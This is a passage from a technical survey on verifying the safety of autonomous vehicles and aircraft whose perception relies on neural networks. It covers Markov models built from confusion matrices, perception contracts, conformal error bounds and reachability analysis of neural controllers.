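Speed also involves a trade-off, since a fast car is less likely to stop needlessly but less likely to stop for a pedestrian. The calculation shows the trade-off, but somebody still has to decide how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid one failure to stop.

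### Separate matrices for each distance

The example uses the same error rates at every distance, which is unrealistic. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's thesis, divides the objects in the nuScenes dataset into distance bands and gives a separate confusion matrix for each. As the car approaches the crossing, the chain switches from one matrix to the next. These are the shares of objects that PointPillars, a laser-based detector, labelled correctly:

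| Distance | Pedestrians | Vehicles and other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 64% | 90% |
| 11–20 m | 66% | 86% |
| 21–30 m | 62% | 77% |
| 31–40 m | 60% | 69% |
| 41–50 m | no labelled pedestrians | 62% |
| All distances | 63% | 76% |

For obstacles, the overall figure of 76% is too low for the last 10 metres and too high for the distances at which a fast car has to start braking. For pedestrians, distance makes little difference.

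The chapter also changes what counts as a correct detection. A car that has to stop for a group of pedestrians doesn't need to detect each of them, so the matrix can record whether the detector reported at least one pedestrian in a distance band. This raises the computed chance of stopping, but the rule is too lenient, because a band still counts as correct if the detector finds a pedestrian behind the car and misses one in front. Dividing each band into patches about as wide as a car gave a result between those from counting individual pedestrians and counting whole bands. The detector's output is the same under all three rules, so a computed probability of failure means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

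Even the best of these results fell far short of the 99.9999% or higher success rates that safety-critical applications often require. According to the chapter, this is partly because the detector used only one kind of sensor and partly because the chain lacks a tracker, which can keep an isolated miss from changing what the car does.

### Probabilities for the taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the same construction to TaxiNet, using the confusion matrix for headings shown earlier and a similar one for positions. When the aircraft points straight, for instance, the network outputs "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021. The two requirements are that the aircraft stays within 8 metres of the line and that its heading stays within 35 degrees of the line's direction. The model treats position and heading errors as independent, although a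 joint matrix could remove this simplification.

A reader can calculate the first few moves by hand from the published probabilities. An aircraft that starts on the line and points straight should go straight, but in the model it does so with a probability of only 61%. It turns right with a probability of 27%, mostly because the network mislabels the straight heading as "left", and turns left with a probability of 12%.

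After a wrong right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and points right. It then has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which would exceed the heading limit. Turning left twice is far less likely than turning right twice, and the total chance of breaking the heading requirement within two moves is about 0.98%.

The aircraft can also leave the taxiway in three moves, if it turns right and then goes straight twice when it should turn back:

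0.27 × 0.20 × 0.17 ≈ 0.9%.

The corresponding product for the left side is about 0.006%, roughly 160 times smaller, mainly because the network has much lower recall for right headings.

The model is so coarse that a single move can take the aircraft from one position class to the next. Its percentages are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a real aircraft would leave a taxiway.

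### What a runtime guard changes

One such comparison concerns a runtime guard, which rejects images that the network is likely to get wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of neuron activity that went with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The guard rejects any image that produces one of these patterns, and the system takes another image. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts, for example by handing control to the pilot.

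The guard passed 82.1% of the 11,108 test images. The table below compares the system with and without the guard. The last two rows are calculated from the published probabilities.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position class | 62% | 66% |
| Correct heading class | 70% | 76% |
| Breaks the heading limit within two moves | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |

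A modest gain in accuracy more than halves the chance of failure, because a failure requires several errors and the guard makes most of them rarer.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also report that the system very rarely aborts. In the model, each new image has a 17.9% chance of rejection regardless of whether the previous one was rejected, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But two images taken moments apart from nearly the same place are almost identical. If low sun causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine, so the real system might abort much more often.

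### How certain are these probabilities?

These numbers come from a finite set of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the probability of failure from the counts behind each entry in the matrices. The intervals were narrower with the guard than without it.

FACT could handle at most four time steps (three moves) within two hours, while PRISM computed a single estimate for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. Even the four-step result required leaving out every error that never occurred in the data. For example, the network did not assign the label "right" to any of the 2,101 images with a left heading, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.14% at 95% confidence. In the one case that FACT could compute both with and without the unseen errors, including them made little difference.

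A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from the number of images. It assumes that the images are independent samples of what the camera will record in service, and that service conditions stay the same. In the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu called this an average-case analysis and argued that a system should be safe at least in the average case. On that view, a bad result is a strong reason to reject a design, but a good result is only a first step towards approving it.

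### Interval Markov models

Another way to handle the uncertainty is to model the system as an interval Markov decision process, which gives each move a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The model checker computes two probabilities of meeting the requirement, one using the least favourable values in every range and one using the most favourable. Peper and colleagues build such a model from data, and each of its states pairs the true state with the estimated one.

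A range based only on the number of images is still too narrow, as Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, point out. A model with finitely many states has to treat all distances between, say, 20 and 30 metres alike, but a detector usually does better at 20 metres than at 30. Their method deals with both problems in three steps:

1. Divide the distances into bins.
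2. For each bin, compute a confidence interval for the share of images in which the detector finds the object.
3. Fit a smooth curve of detection rate against distance to all the data, and widen each interval in both directions by the amount the curve changes across the bin.

For example, suppose the detector finds the object in 180 of the 200 images in one bin. The detection rate is 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.85 to 0.94. If the fitted curve changes by 0.08 across the bin, the range widens to between 0.77 and 1. Suppose also that the car crashes if the detector misses the object five times in a row within this bin. At a detection rate of 0.9, the probability of a crash is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. At the lowest rate in the range, 0.77, it is 0.23⁵ ≈ 0.0006, about 64 times as high.

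The confidence required in each interval also depends on the number of bins, because any one of the intervals could be wrong. To have 95% confidence in a result that uses 20 bins, the engineer needs 99.75% confidence in each interval. Narrow bins contain few images, which widens the intervals in the second step. Wide bins avoid this but need more widening in the third step.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator. A car approached a parked car at 20 metres per second from 50 metres away and had to stop at least 5 metres short of it. In 500 runs the car crashed 330 times, so the true probability of success was between 30% and 38%. The ranges from the full method contained this interval for every bin width they tried. When they used single estimates instead of intervals, the result never contained the true probability. When they left out the third step, the result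 contained the true probability only for narrow bins.

A range must also be narrow to be useful, since a range from 0 to 100% always contains the true value. In a related test with made-up detection rates, the method's ranges became quite wide for large bins. The method's proof also assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much across each bin as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this assumption largely held in their tests, but they haven't proved it in general.

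A perception component can also express uncertainty by outputting a set of possible states instead of one. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* adapts the Markov model to this case. The adapted model includes the probability of each set given each true state, and the set determines which actions the controller may take. All of these models describe the conditions in which the data were collected, so using them in a new environment requires separate evidence.

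### When errors are not independent

The calculation with five misses in a row multiplied five probabilities of 0.1, which is correct only if the misses are independent. Suppose a car is safe as long as the detector finds an obstacle in at least one of five frames, and the detector misses it in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the car fails with probability 0.00001. If the detector always misses the obstacle in either all five frames or none, the probability is 0.1. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, but the probability of failure differs by a factor of 10,000.

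Real detectors lie somewhere in between. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe misses by a small Markov chain of their own, with one state for "detected" and one for "missed". This lets a tester choose the overall share of misses and the typical length of a gap separately. If m is the share of frames missed and a is the chance that a miss follows a miss, the probability of missing five given frames in a row is m × a⁴. With m = 0.1, this gives:

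| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a gap | Chance of missing all five frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 1.1 frames | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 5 frames | 0.041 |
| 0.95 | 20 frames | 0.081 |
| 1 (misses coincide) | the whole run | 0.1 |

Most of the increase comes early, and an average gap of only two frames already makes failure more than 600 times as likely.

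A tracker makes short gaps harmless but does not remove the problem. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses, when five further misses lead to a crash with a stopped car. A crash therefore takes 14 misses in a row. If the detector misses 10% of frames independently, the probability is 10⁻¹⁴, which is small enough to ignore. If instead 80% of misses follow another miss, the probability is about 0.5%.

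Short gaps in detection can be dangerous when the software handles them badly. In simulated highway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found collisions in 27.3% of runs when the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the distance between the vehicles fell below 1 metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without the errors. An attacker can cause such gaps deliberately, in which case there is no reason to expect the errors to be independent.

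Correlation can also make failure less likely. The fast car in the pedestrian example needs ten suitable labels in a row, and with independent labels it gets them only 9% of the time. If the perception component gave the same label throughout the approach, the car would stop correctly whenever that label was "pedestrian", which is 67% of the time. An engineer can't treat independence as a cautious default, because it underestimates the probability of failure when one correct output is enough for safety. It overestimates that probability when a single wrong output is enough for failure.

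The interval models partly protect against correlated errors. Their bounds remain valid as long as the chance of a detection, given everything that has happened so far in the run, stays within the stated range. In the example with a range of 0.77 to 1, the chance of a miss may rise to 0.23 after an earlier miss, but not to 0.8.

### Models that include correlation

Errors are often correlated because the frames of a run share the same weather and light. Suppose the detector misses 37% of frames in the quarter of runs that take place in low sun, and 1% in the rest. It still misses 10% of frames overall, but the chance of five misses in a row is about 0.25 × 0.37⁵ ≈ 0.0017, 170 times what it would be if misses were independent.

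*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* addresses this cause by building a separate perception model for each environmental condition. The errors within one condition can then be closer to independent, and the results show which condition is dangerous. But some causes of correlated errors persist within a condition. A detector that misses a pedestrian because of her dark coat will probably miss her in the next frame too.

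Other researchers model the sequence of errors directly. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) replaces the sensors and the perception component in a simulator with a perception error model, a program that takes the true list of objects and returns a list with realistic errors. The rest of the driving software runs as usual, so the simulation shows how it responds to detection gaps of different lengths. This takes much less computation than simulating camera images. Some of the earlier models it reviews learn from data how errors in an object's position and size develop over time. Most of these studies used private datasets, which prevents a direct comparison of how realistic the models are.

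For simple control tasks, mathematical analysis can replace the simulation. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines random measurement noise with a Markov chain that switches detection on and off. It derives a condition under which the controlled system's error, such as the deviation from the desired following distance, stays bounded in its average squared value.

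A simple case shows why the length of the gaps matters. Suppose the error shrinks at a rate a while the car detects the vehicle ahead and grows at a rate b while it doesn't. Gaps begin at a rate λ and end at a rate μ, so the average gap lasts 1/μ. The condition then reduces to

λb < a(μ − 2b).

Suppose a is 1 per second, b is 0.5 per second, and the detector misses the vehicle 10% of the time, so λ = μ/9. The condition then holds only if the average gap is shorter than about 0.94 seconds. If the average gap is longer, the error still shrinks in a typical run, but occasional very long gaps make it grow so much that the average squared error increases without bound.

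Yan and colleagues prove a result about an average at each moment, not about the chance of a collision during a trip. The result also requires the vehicle's motion to follow a linear model, or a further controller to compensate where it doesn't.

Every model of this kind needs data on how long gaps last. Labelled video can provide this data if the labels are frequent enough. In the highway simulation, collisions began when gaps reached about 0.4 seconds, and a gap of that length can fall entirely between two labelled frames of nuScenes.

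## How accurate must perception be for the system to be safe?

The previous section used a table of perception errors to calculate how often the system would fail. An engineer can also start from the system requirement and derive which errors the perception component can make without violating it. This avoids having to define correct perception in terms of pixels. The permitted error usually depends on the vehicle's state.

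### Working backwards in a lane

Let p be a car's offset from the centre of its lane in metres, positive to the right. The requirement is that p stays between −1 and 1. At each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimated offset:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ − p̂ₜ/2.

With perfect estimates the offset halves at every step. If the estimate has an error d, so that p̂ = p + d, the next offset is (p − d)/2. It stays within 1 metre as long as p − d is between −2 and 2. An error in either direction is therefore safe if

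|d| ≤ 2 − |p|.

This allows an error of 2 metres at the centre and 1 metre at the edge, although the limit at the edge depends on the direction of the error. A car 1 metre right of centre can overestimate its offset by up to 3 metres, because it then steers too far left but stays in the lane. If it underestimates the offset by more than 1 metre, it steers further right and leaves the lane.

A single limit for all positions would have to be the smallest of these values, 1 metre. Here are two invented detectors that both break that limit, with the largest error each can make in either direction:

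| True offset (m) | Allowed error (m) | Detector A (m) | Detector B (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Detector A can err by up to 1.5 metres at the centre, but by less towards the edge. The next offset is never more than (|p| + 1.5 − |p|)/2 = 0.75 metres, so the car is safe. Detector B can fail by estimating −0.5 metres wherever the car is. The car then moves 0.25 metres to the right at each step, reaches the edge after four steps and leaves the lane on the fifth. If the test images cover the lane evenly, the largest possible error at each position averages 1 metre for both detectors.

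Mitra and colleagues note that a uniform error limit can work where conditions hardly change, but becomes too restrictive as they vary more.

### The two conditions of a perception contract

A perception contract M gives a set of allowed estimates M(s) for each true state s. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: for every relevant state s and every environment e in the chosen range, the component's actual estimate h(g(s, e)) is in M(s).
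- Correctness: the system meets its requirement whichever estimates from M(s) the controller receives.

In the lane example, M(p) contains every estimate within 2 − |p| of the true offset. The calculation above proves correctness. Conformance depends on the detector, and only detector A conforms.

The proof that the two conditions make the system safe is by induction. Suppose the car is within 1 metre of the centre now. Conformance puts the estimate in M(p), and correctness ensures that every estimate in M(p) leads to a next offset within 1 metre. The same argument applies at every later step. The detector has to conform only for offsets of up to 1 metre, because the car never goes further.

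*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses this one-step form, in which the system must never leave a given set of safe states. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for requirements that change during a run, such as a corridor that narrows as an aircraft approaches the runway. Proving correctness then means computing every state the system could reach under the contract.

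Loosening the contract makes it easier for a detector to meet, but harder to guarantee that the car stays in its lane. Every detector meets a contract that allows all estimates, but that contract doesn't guarantee the car stays in its lane. Allowing only the exact value would guarantee it, but no real detector is that accurate.

Engineers can prove correctness with established methods, since it involves only the contract, the controller and the plant. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues explain in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) that engineers can test conformance but not prove it, because nobody has a formal description of which images belong to which true state.

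### Why the centre of the lane can be the hardest place

The method began with Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. They studied a simulated electric car that uses LaneNet, a published network for detecting lane markings. They divided the car's positions and headings into cells and built one piece of the contract for each:

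1. Fit a linear function to the network's estimates on images with known true values. This gives the centre of the allowed set, including any systematic bias in the estimates.
2. Analyse the controller's code to find which estimates would be unsafe.
3. Make the set as large as possible around its centre without including an unsafe estimate.

The resulting contract is correct by construction, so the remaining task is to measure how many real estimates fall inside it. In some cells more than 90% did, but the match was sometimes poor when the car was in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead, which should be the safest state.

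The work of Astorga and colleagues on the same kind of car suggests an explanation. Proofs often use a stricter rule than "stay in the lane", such as "never get further from the centre". In the lane example, the stricter rule reverses the pattern of allowed errors:

| True offset (m) | Stay within 1 m | Never move further out | Move further out only within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
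| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under the strict rule, a car exactly at the centre needs a perfect estimate, because any error moves it away. Astorga and colleagues found the same problem with their strict rule, which applied to a combined measure of offset and heading. A tiny error could put the car's estimated position on the wrong side of the centre line, and the controller would then steer the car slightly outwards. They relaxed the rule to let the measure grow as long as it stayed below a threshold, as in the last column. The car still couldn't leave the lane, and the apparent failures near the centre disappeared.

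### Learning a contract from images

Astorga and colleagues let a program search for the contract. It starts with pairs of true and estimated values from images on which the controller's response was safe, and then repeats two steps:

1. A learning algorithm builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, that accepts all the safe pairs and rejects any known unsafe ones.
2. A solver looks for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the rule. If it finds one, the program adds the pair to the unsafe examples and builds a new tree. Otherwise the tree becomes the contract.

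The contracts are readable but hard to guess. In one example, if the sum of the offset and heading errors is below 0.163, the heading error alone must be less than 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. If the sum is above 0.163, it must be less than 0.415, and a further condition involving the car's true offset, true heading and estimated heading must also hold.

The method was tested on the lane-keeping car and on a simulated farm robot that drives between rows of corn 76 centimetres apart. The contracts reportedly also fitted well to new images recorded while the vehicles were driving. Some images could not be part of any contract. When the car was at the edge of the lane and pointing outwards, the network often failed and the controller drove off the road.

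The correctness check also falls short of a proof, as Astorga and colleagues acknowledge. The solver sometimes returned pairs that the tree had already excluded, because of rounding and approximated trigonometry. If it returned only such pairs, they accepted the contract.

A contract makes a test drive more informative. A car may stay in its lane despite a bad estimate because it is moving slowly on a dry road. If the contract covers a range of speeds and road conditions, checking the estimate against it shows whether the estimate would have been safe across that range.

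### Finding the light in which an aircraft can land

Li and colleagues use contracts to find a system's operational design domain. Their algorithm begins with a wide range of starting states and environments and proceeds as follows:

1. Sample images from this range and fit a contract. Ordinary regression gives the typical estimate for each true state, and a second regression gives a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the estimates.
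2. Compute all the states that the system could reach under the contract.
3. If they all meet the requirement, return the contract and the environments it covers.
4. If at some moment they all break it, return the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, split the starting states into smaller groups, remove environments in which the estimates are poor, and start again.

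The algorithm always keeps one environment in which the system is known to work. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually stops if the contract converges to the network's actual behaviour as the range of environments narrows, and if the system passes or fails by a clear margin.

The main test simulated an aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A network finds marked points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The tests varied the ambient light, on a scale where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway.

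After 12 rounds, the algorithm had removed many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It had also removed a patch with nearly normal ambient light (0.95 to 1.1) and the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees, where glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the points. At the same sun angles but in dim ambient light (0.4 to 0.6), perception was reliable because the sun made up for the missing light. Separate limits on ambient light and sun angle would have either included the glare or excluded the safe dim conditions.

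The second test was a drone flying through a series of gates in a realistic simulation of a laboratory, with varying fog and light. Li and colleagues checked both results with random simulated runs:

| | Landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| Intended share of estimates inside the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Runs in accepted conditions that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Runs in rejected conditions that broke the requirement | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

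For a wider range of starting heights, the landing algorithm returned a counterexample instead of a contract. All 30 simulated landings from those starting states and conditions broke the requirement.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a stronger requirement, that the system converge on its intended path rather than only stay inside a region.

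### How many images are enough?

The number of images in these tests comes from a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality. To be 1 − δ confident that the true share of conforming estimates is at most ε below the measured share, a tester needs

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

independent samples. For the landing, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives about 34,500 images, and Li and colleagues used 40,000. The size of the network doesn't enter the formula. Strictly, though, the formula applies to a contract chosen before the tester draws the images, whereas Li and colleagues fitted the contract to the same images. A separate test set would give cleaner evidence.

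The proof of safety requires every estimate in a landing to be inside the contract. In the 30 landings in accepted conditions, 29,590 of 30,000 estimates (98.6%) were inside. This is better than the 90% target, but about 14 estimates per landing were still outside, and one landing left the computed set of reachable states. The proof therefore doesn't cover these landings, and the evidence for their safety comes from testing. All 30 landings met the requirement, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, at 95% confidence.

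### Which labels keep the aircraft on the taxiway?

For a system with few labels, an engineer can derive the allowed outputs without any images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues do this for TaxiNet, the experimental taxiing system from the first section, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They model only the controller and the aircraft's motion, and let the network output anything at each step. An algorithm then finds and removes every sequence of outputs that could lead to a violation. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption about perception, meaning that it rules out no more sequences than safety requires.

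Their smallest model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight and right), so the network has nine possible outputs. The two requirements are those of the previous section: staying on the taxiway and within the heading limit. Each of the controller's three actions follows from three of the nine outputs. The allowed outputs for each true state the aircraft can reach are:

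| True position | True heading | Unsafe actions | Safe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| centre | straight | none | 9 of 9 |
| centre | left | turn left | 6 of 9 |
| centre | right | turn right | 6 of 9 |
| left | straight | turn left | 6 of 9 |
| right | straight | turn right | 6 of 9 |
| left | left | turn left, go straight | 3 of 9 |
| right | right | turn right, go straight | 3 of 9 |

An aircraft that is to the right of the line and pointing right must turn left. The network can safely output "right, right", "right, straight" or "centre, right", since all three make the controller turn left. It can therefore get either the position or the heading wrong. "Centre, straight" is unsafe here but safe while an aircraft pointing right is still in the centre. An accuracy test would count it as an error in both cases.

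A tester can check these conditions one image at a time if the true state is known. The algorithm can also express the assumption in terms of the outputs alone. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight, and the model moves it in a fixed way after each action, so the sequence of outputs determines where it is. For example, any output is safe at the first step, but if it causes a right turn, the next output must cause a left turn. A count from the table shows that 243 of the 729 possible sequences of three outputs are safe.

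The method remains practical with finer position classes. With 101 positions and 303 possible outputs, the model had 92,709 states, but the assumption had only 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

The proof shows that, in the model, any network that keeps to the safe sequences keeps the aircraft safe, whatever the weather. It doesn't show that TaxiNet keeps to them. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the network's measured error rates to estimate the probability that it departs from the safe sequences at least once. This probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

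A requirement that allows no exceptions may be too strict for a real network to meet. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool, Pacti, that takes a minimum probability of success for the whole system and derives a contract for perception from it. The contract allows occasional errors, including some that cause a failure.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets an error bound for a whole run instead of a single image, without assuming a shape for the error distribution. Suppose a tester records the largest perception error in each of 99 runs and sorts the 99 values. The 95th smallest is the bound. If a new run is generated in the same way as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the bound.

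With n recorded runs and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the k-th smallest value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 runs, because with fewer, k is larger than n and there is no finite bound. A 99.9999% guarantee would need at least 999,999 runs.

The guarantee requires the recorded runs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive images from one run aren't, because errors in neighbouring frames are related. Representing each run by its largest error solves this problem. Errors within a run can then be correlated in any way, unlike in the Markov chains of the previous section.

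The disadvantage is that one large error at a difficult moment sets the bound for the whole run. A tester could compute a separate bound for each time step, but all the bounds must hold at once. For 95% confidence over 90 steps, each must hold with about 99.94% probability, which takes at least 1,799 runs and tends to produce wide bounds.

### Error bounds that vary with the state

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the states into regions instead. Perception errors often depend more on where a vehicle is than on how long it has been moving. Their method has four steps:

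1. Use some of the recorded runs to choose the regions. A search algorithm favours divisions that give small bounds in the regions that the system visits early and often.
2. In the remaining runs, record the largest error made in each region.
3. Compute a conformal bound for each region, splitting the permitted failure probability among the regions.
4. Compute all the states that the system can reach if its errors stay within these bounds.

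If the permitted probabilities add up to 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that all the bounds hold throughout a new run, which keeps the system inside the computed states. The first step uses separate runs because choosing regions to fit the calibration errors would make the bounds too small.

In the lane example, suppose this gives a bound of 1.5 metres within half a metre of the centre and 0.8 metres in the rest of the lane, with a permitted failure probability of 2.5% for each region. The contract allows at least 1.5 metres in the inner region and 1 metre in the outer one, so a car that starts in its lane stays there for the whole run with a probability of at least 95%. A single bound of 1.5 metres would not prove this, because it exceeds what the contract allows at the edge of the lane.

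Geng and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that sets a bound for each time step. In Mountain Car, the task of rocking a car out of a valley, a network estimates the car's position from blurred images. The other test used a simulated racing car, a tenth of full size, that takes a corner using laser measurements. Each test had 4,000 runs, half of them for checking the bounds. These are the versions with the smallest reachable sets:

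| Test | Error bounds | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | by time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | by time | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

Smaller reachable sets make it easier to prove a requirement. For Mountain Car, the regions reduced the total size by about a fifth, but the calculation took five times as long. With only two regions, the result was much worse than with time-based bounds. For the racing car, the sizes were almost the same, though the method proved a slightly larger distance from the walls, about 21 centimetres compared with 20.

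The 94.2% is consistent with the 95% guarantee because the guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs, and a particular set can give slightly less.

Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images as a change in conditions because the network was trained on clear ones. However, the calibration runs were also blurred, so the experiment shows that the bounds can account for a network's poor performance in known conditions. It does not show that the bounds would hold if the images became blurred after calibration.

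In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) work in the other direction, training a network to take an estimate and output a set that should contain the true value. On test data from a real quadcopter, the set failed to contain the true position of a landing pad less than 0.2% of the time. A controller that used the sets landed safely, while one that relied on the estimates alone did not. Such sets can also help correct estimates during operation, when the true state is unknown.

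### What each guarantee assumes about the data

| Method | What the proof establishes | What comes from data | What the data must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts of Li and colleagues (2023) | The system is safe if every estimate is inside the contract | The share of estimates inside it | Independent samples with the same mix of states and conditions as in use |
| Weakest assumption | Any network that keeps to the safe outputs is safe | Nothing, until someone tests a particular network | No data needed for the proof |
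| State-dependent bounds | The system stays in the computed states if its errors stay within the bounds | Bounds that hold for a chosen share of whole runs | Exchangeable runs with the same controller, starting states and conditions as in use |

The landing test samples individual images, so the 10% of estimates that may fall outside the contract is an average over the sampled states. Those estimates could all occur in the last few metres before touchdown. Sampling whole runs captures such a cluster where it occurs, but the results depend on the controller. If an engineer changes the steering rule, the vehicle visits different states, and the old runs no longer support the bounds. If a contract holds for every state in a region, perception still conforms to it after that change, and only the contract's correctness needs a new proof.

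The proofs also need a vehicle model that includes everything the real vehicle can do. Astorga and colleagues suggest representing a skid, for example, as a range of possible movements, without modelling how wet the road is. If the model leaves out skids, a car can leave its lane even though every estimate met the contract.

All of these experiments except the quadcopter landing used simulated sensor data, so the measured error rates and bounds describe the network's performance in the simulator. Applying them to a real vehicle requires new data from that vehicle's sensors.

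## What can be proved when a neural network is the controller?

The lane-keeping car in the previous section is easy to analyse because its controller is a one-line rule. A neural network that does the same job is a formula with hundreds or thousands of terms, and nobody can check by hand what it outputs for every state. Proof tools instead compute limits on the network's outputs for a range of states at once. Most assume that the controller receives the true state, for example from accurate instruments.

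### Moving a set of states through the loop

The standard method is reachability analysis, which computes the reachable set, all the states the system can be in at a given time. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, note that no algorithm can compute this set exactly for every system that mixes continuous motion with switching. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones.

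In the cruise-control benchmark, the network acts ten times a second. One round of the analysis works like this:

1. Take a set that contains every possible current state. In the first round, these are the benchmark's starting states.
2. Enclose the network's outputs, by computing a range that contains the acceleration command for every state in the set.
3. Move the whole set through the plant's equations for a tenth of a second, allowing every command in that range.
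4. Check all the states along the way against the requirement.
5. Repeat from the new set.

Fifty rounds cover the benchmark's five seconds. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, every run from the starting set, simulated or not, is safe for those five seconds. To prove that a system reaches a goal, the tool must find a time when the entire set lies inside the goal region.

If a set does contain a forbidden state, the result is inconclusive, because that state may be one of the extra states that the system never reaches. Proving that the system is unsafe takes an actual run that breaks the requirement. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, begins by simulating random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds, because an ordinary simulation is only approximate.

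Kresse and colleagues give an example of an inconclusive result. Their controller for a simulated car was safe in 1,000 random runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. The controller assigns one fixed action to each cell of a grid of states, and changing the action in 39 cells was enough to obtain a proof of safety. The proof did not settle whether the original controller was unsafe. The random runs may have missed a rare failure, since they almost never reached some of the changed cells, or the computed sets may have been too large.

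### How enclosures grow

Let the next state be x + u, where the controller outputs u = −0.5x, and let x start between 1 and 2. Each step halves the state, so the true sets are [0.5, 1] and then [0.25, 0.5]. A tool that bounds x and u separately gets much larger sets:

| Step | True set | Computed bounds on x | Computed bounds on u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [−1, −0.5] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [−0.75, 0] |
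| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] | [−0.75, 0.375] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.875] | [−0.9375, 0.75] |

The lower limit of 0 at the first step comes from adding x = 1 and u = −1, although the controller outputs −1 only when x is 2. The true set halves in width at every step, while the computed set becomes 1.5 times as wide. After ten steps, the true width is about 0.001 and the computed width is almost 58. If the requirement is that x never becomes negative, the system always meets it, but this analysis cannot prove this from the second step onward.

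The shape a tool uses to store sets can also make them grow. Suppose the tool stores every set as an upright box, and the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square has twice its area. If the tool draws a new box after every such turn, the area doubles each time, although the true set stays the same size. This is called the wrapping effect.

### Keeping the state and the action linked

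In the example, substituting the controller's formula before computing bounds fixes the problem, because x + u = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which gives exactly [0.5, 1]. A real network has no formula this simple, so tools approximate it with a simple formula and a guaranteed limit on the error.

Linear bounds enclose the network's output between two straight lines, or two planes if the network has several inputs. Suppose a tool proves that u is always within 0.1 of −0.5x. The next state is then within 0.1 of 0.5x, so it is between 0.4 and 1.1. Each later step halves the accumulated error and adds up to 0.1 more, so the total error stays below 0.2 however long the run lasts.

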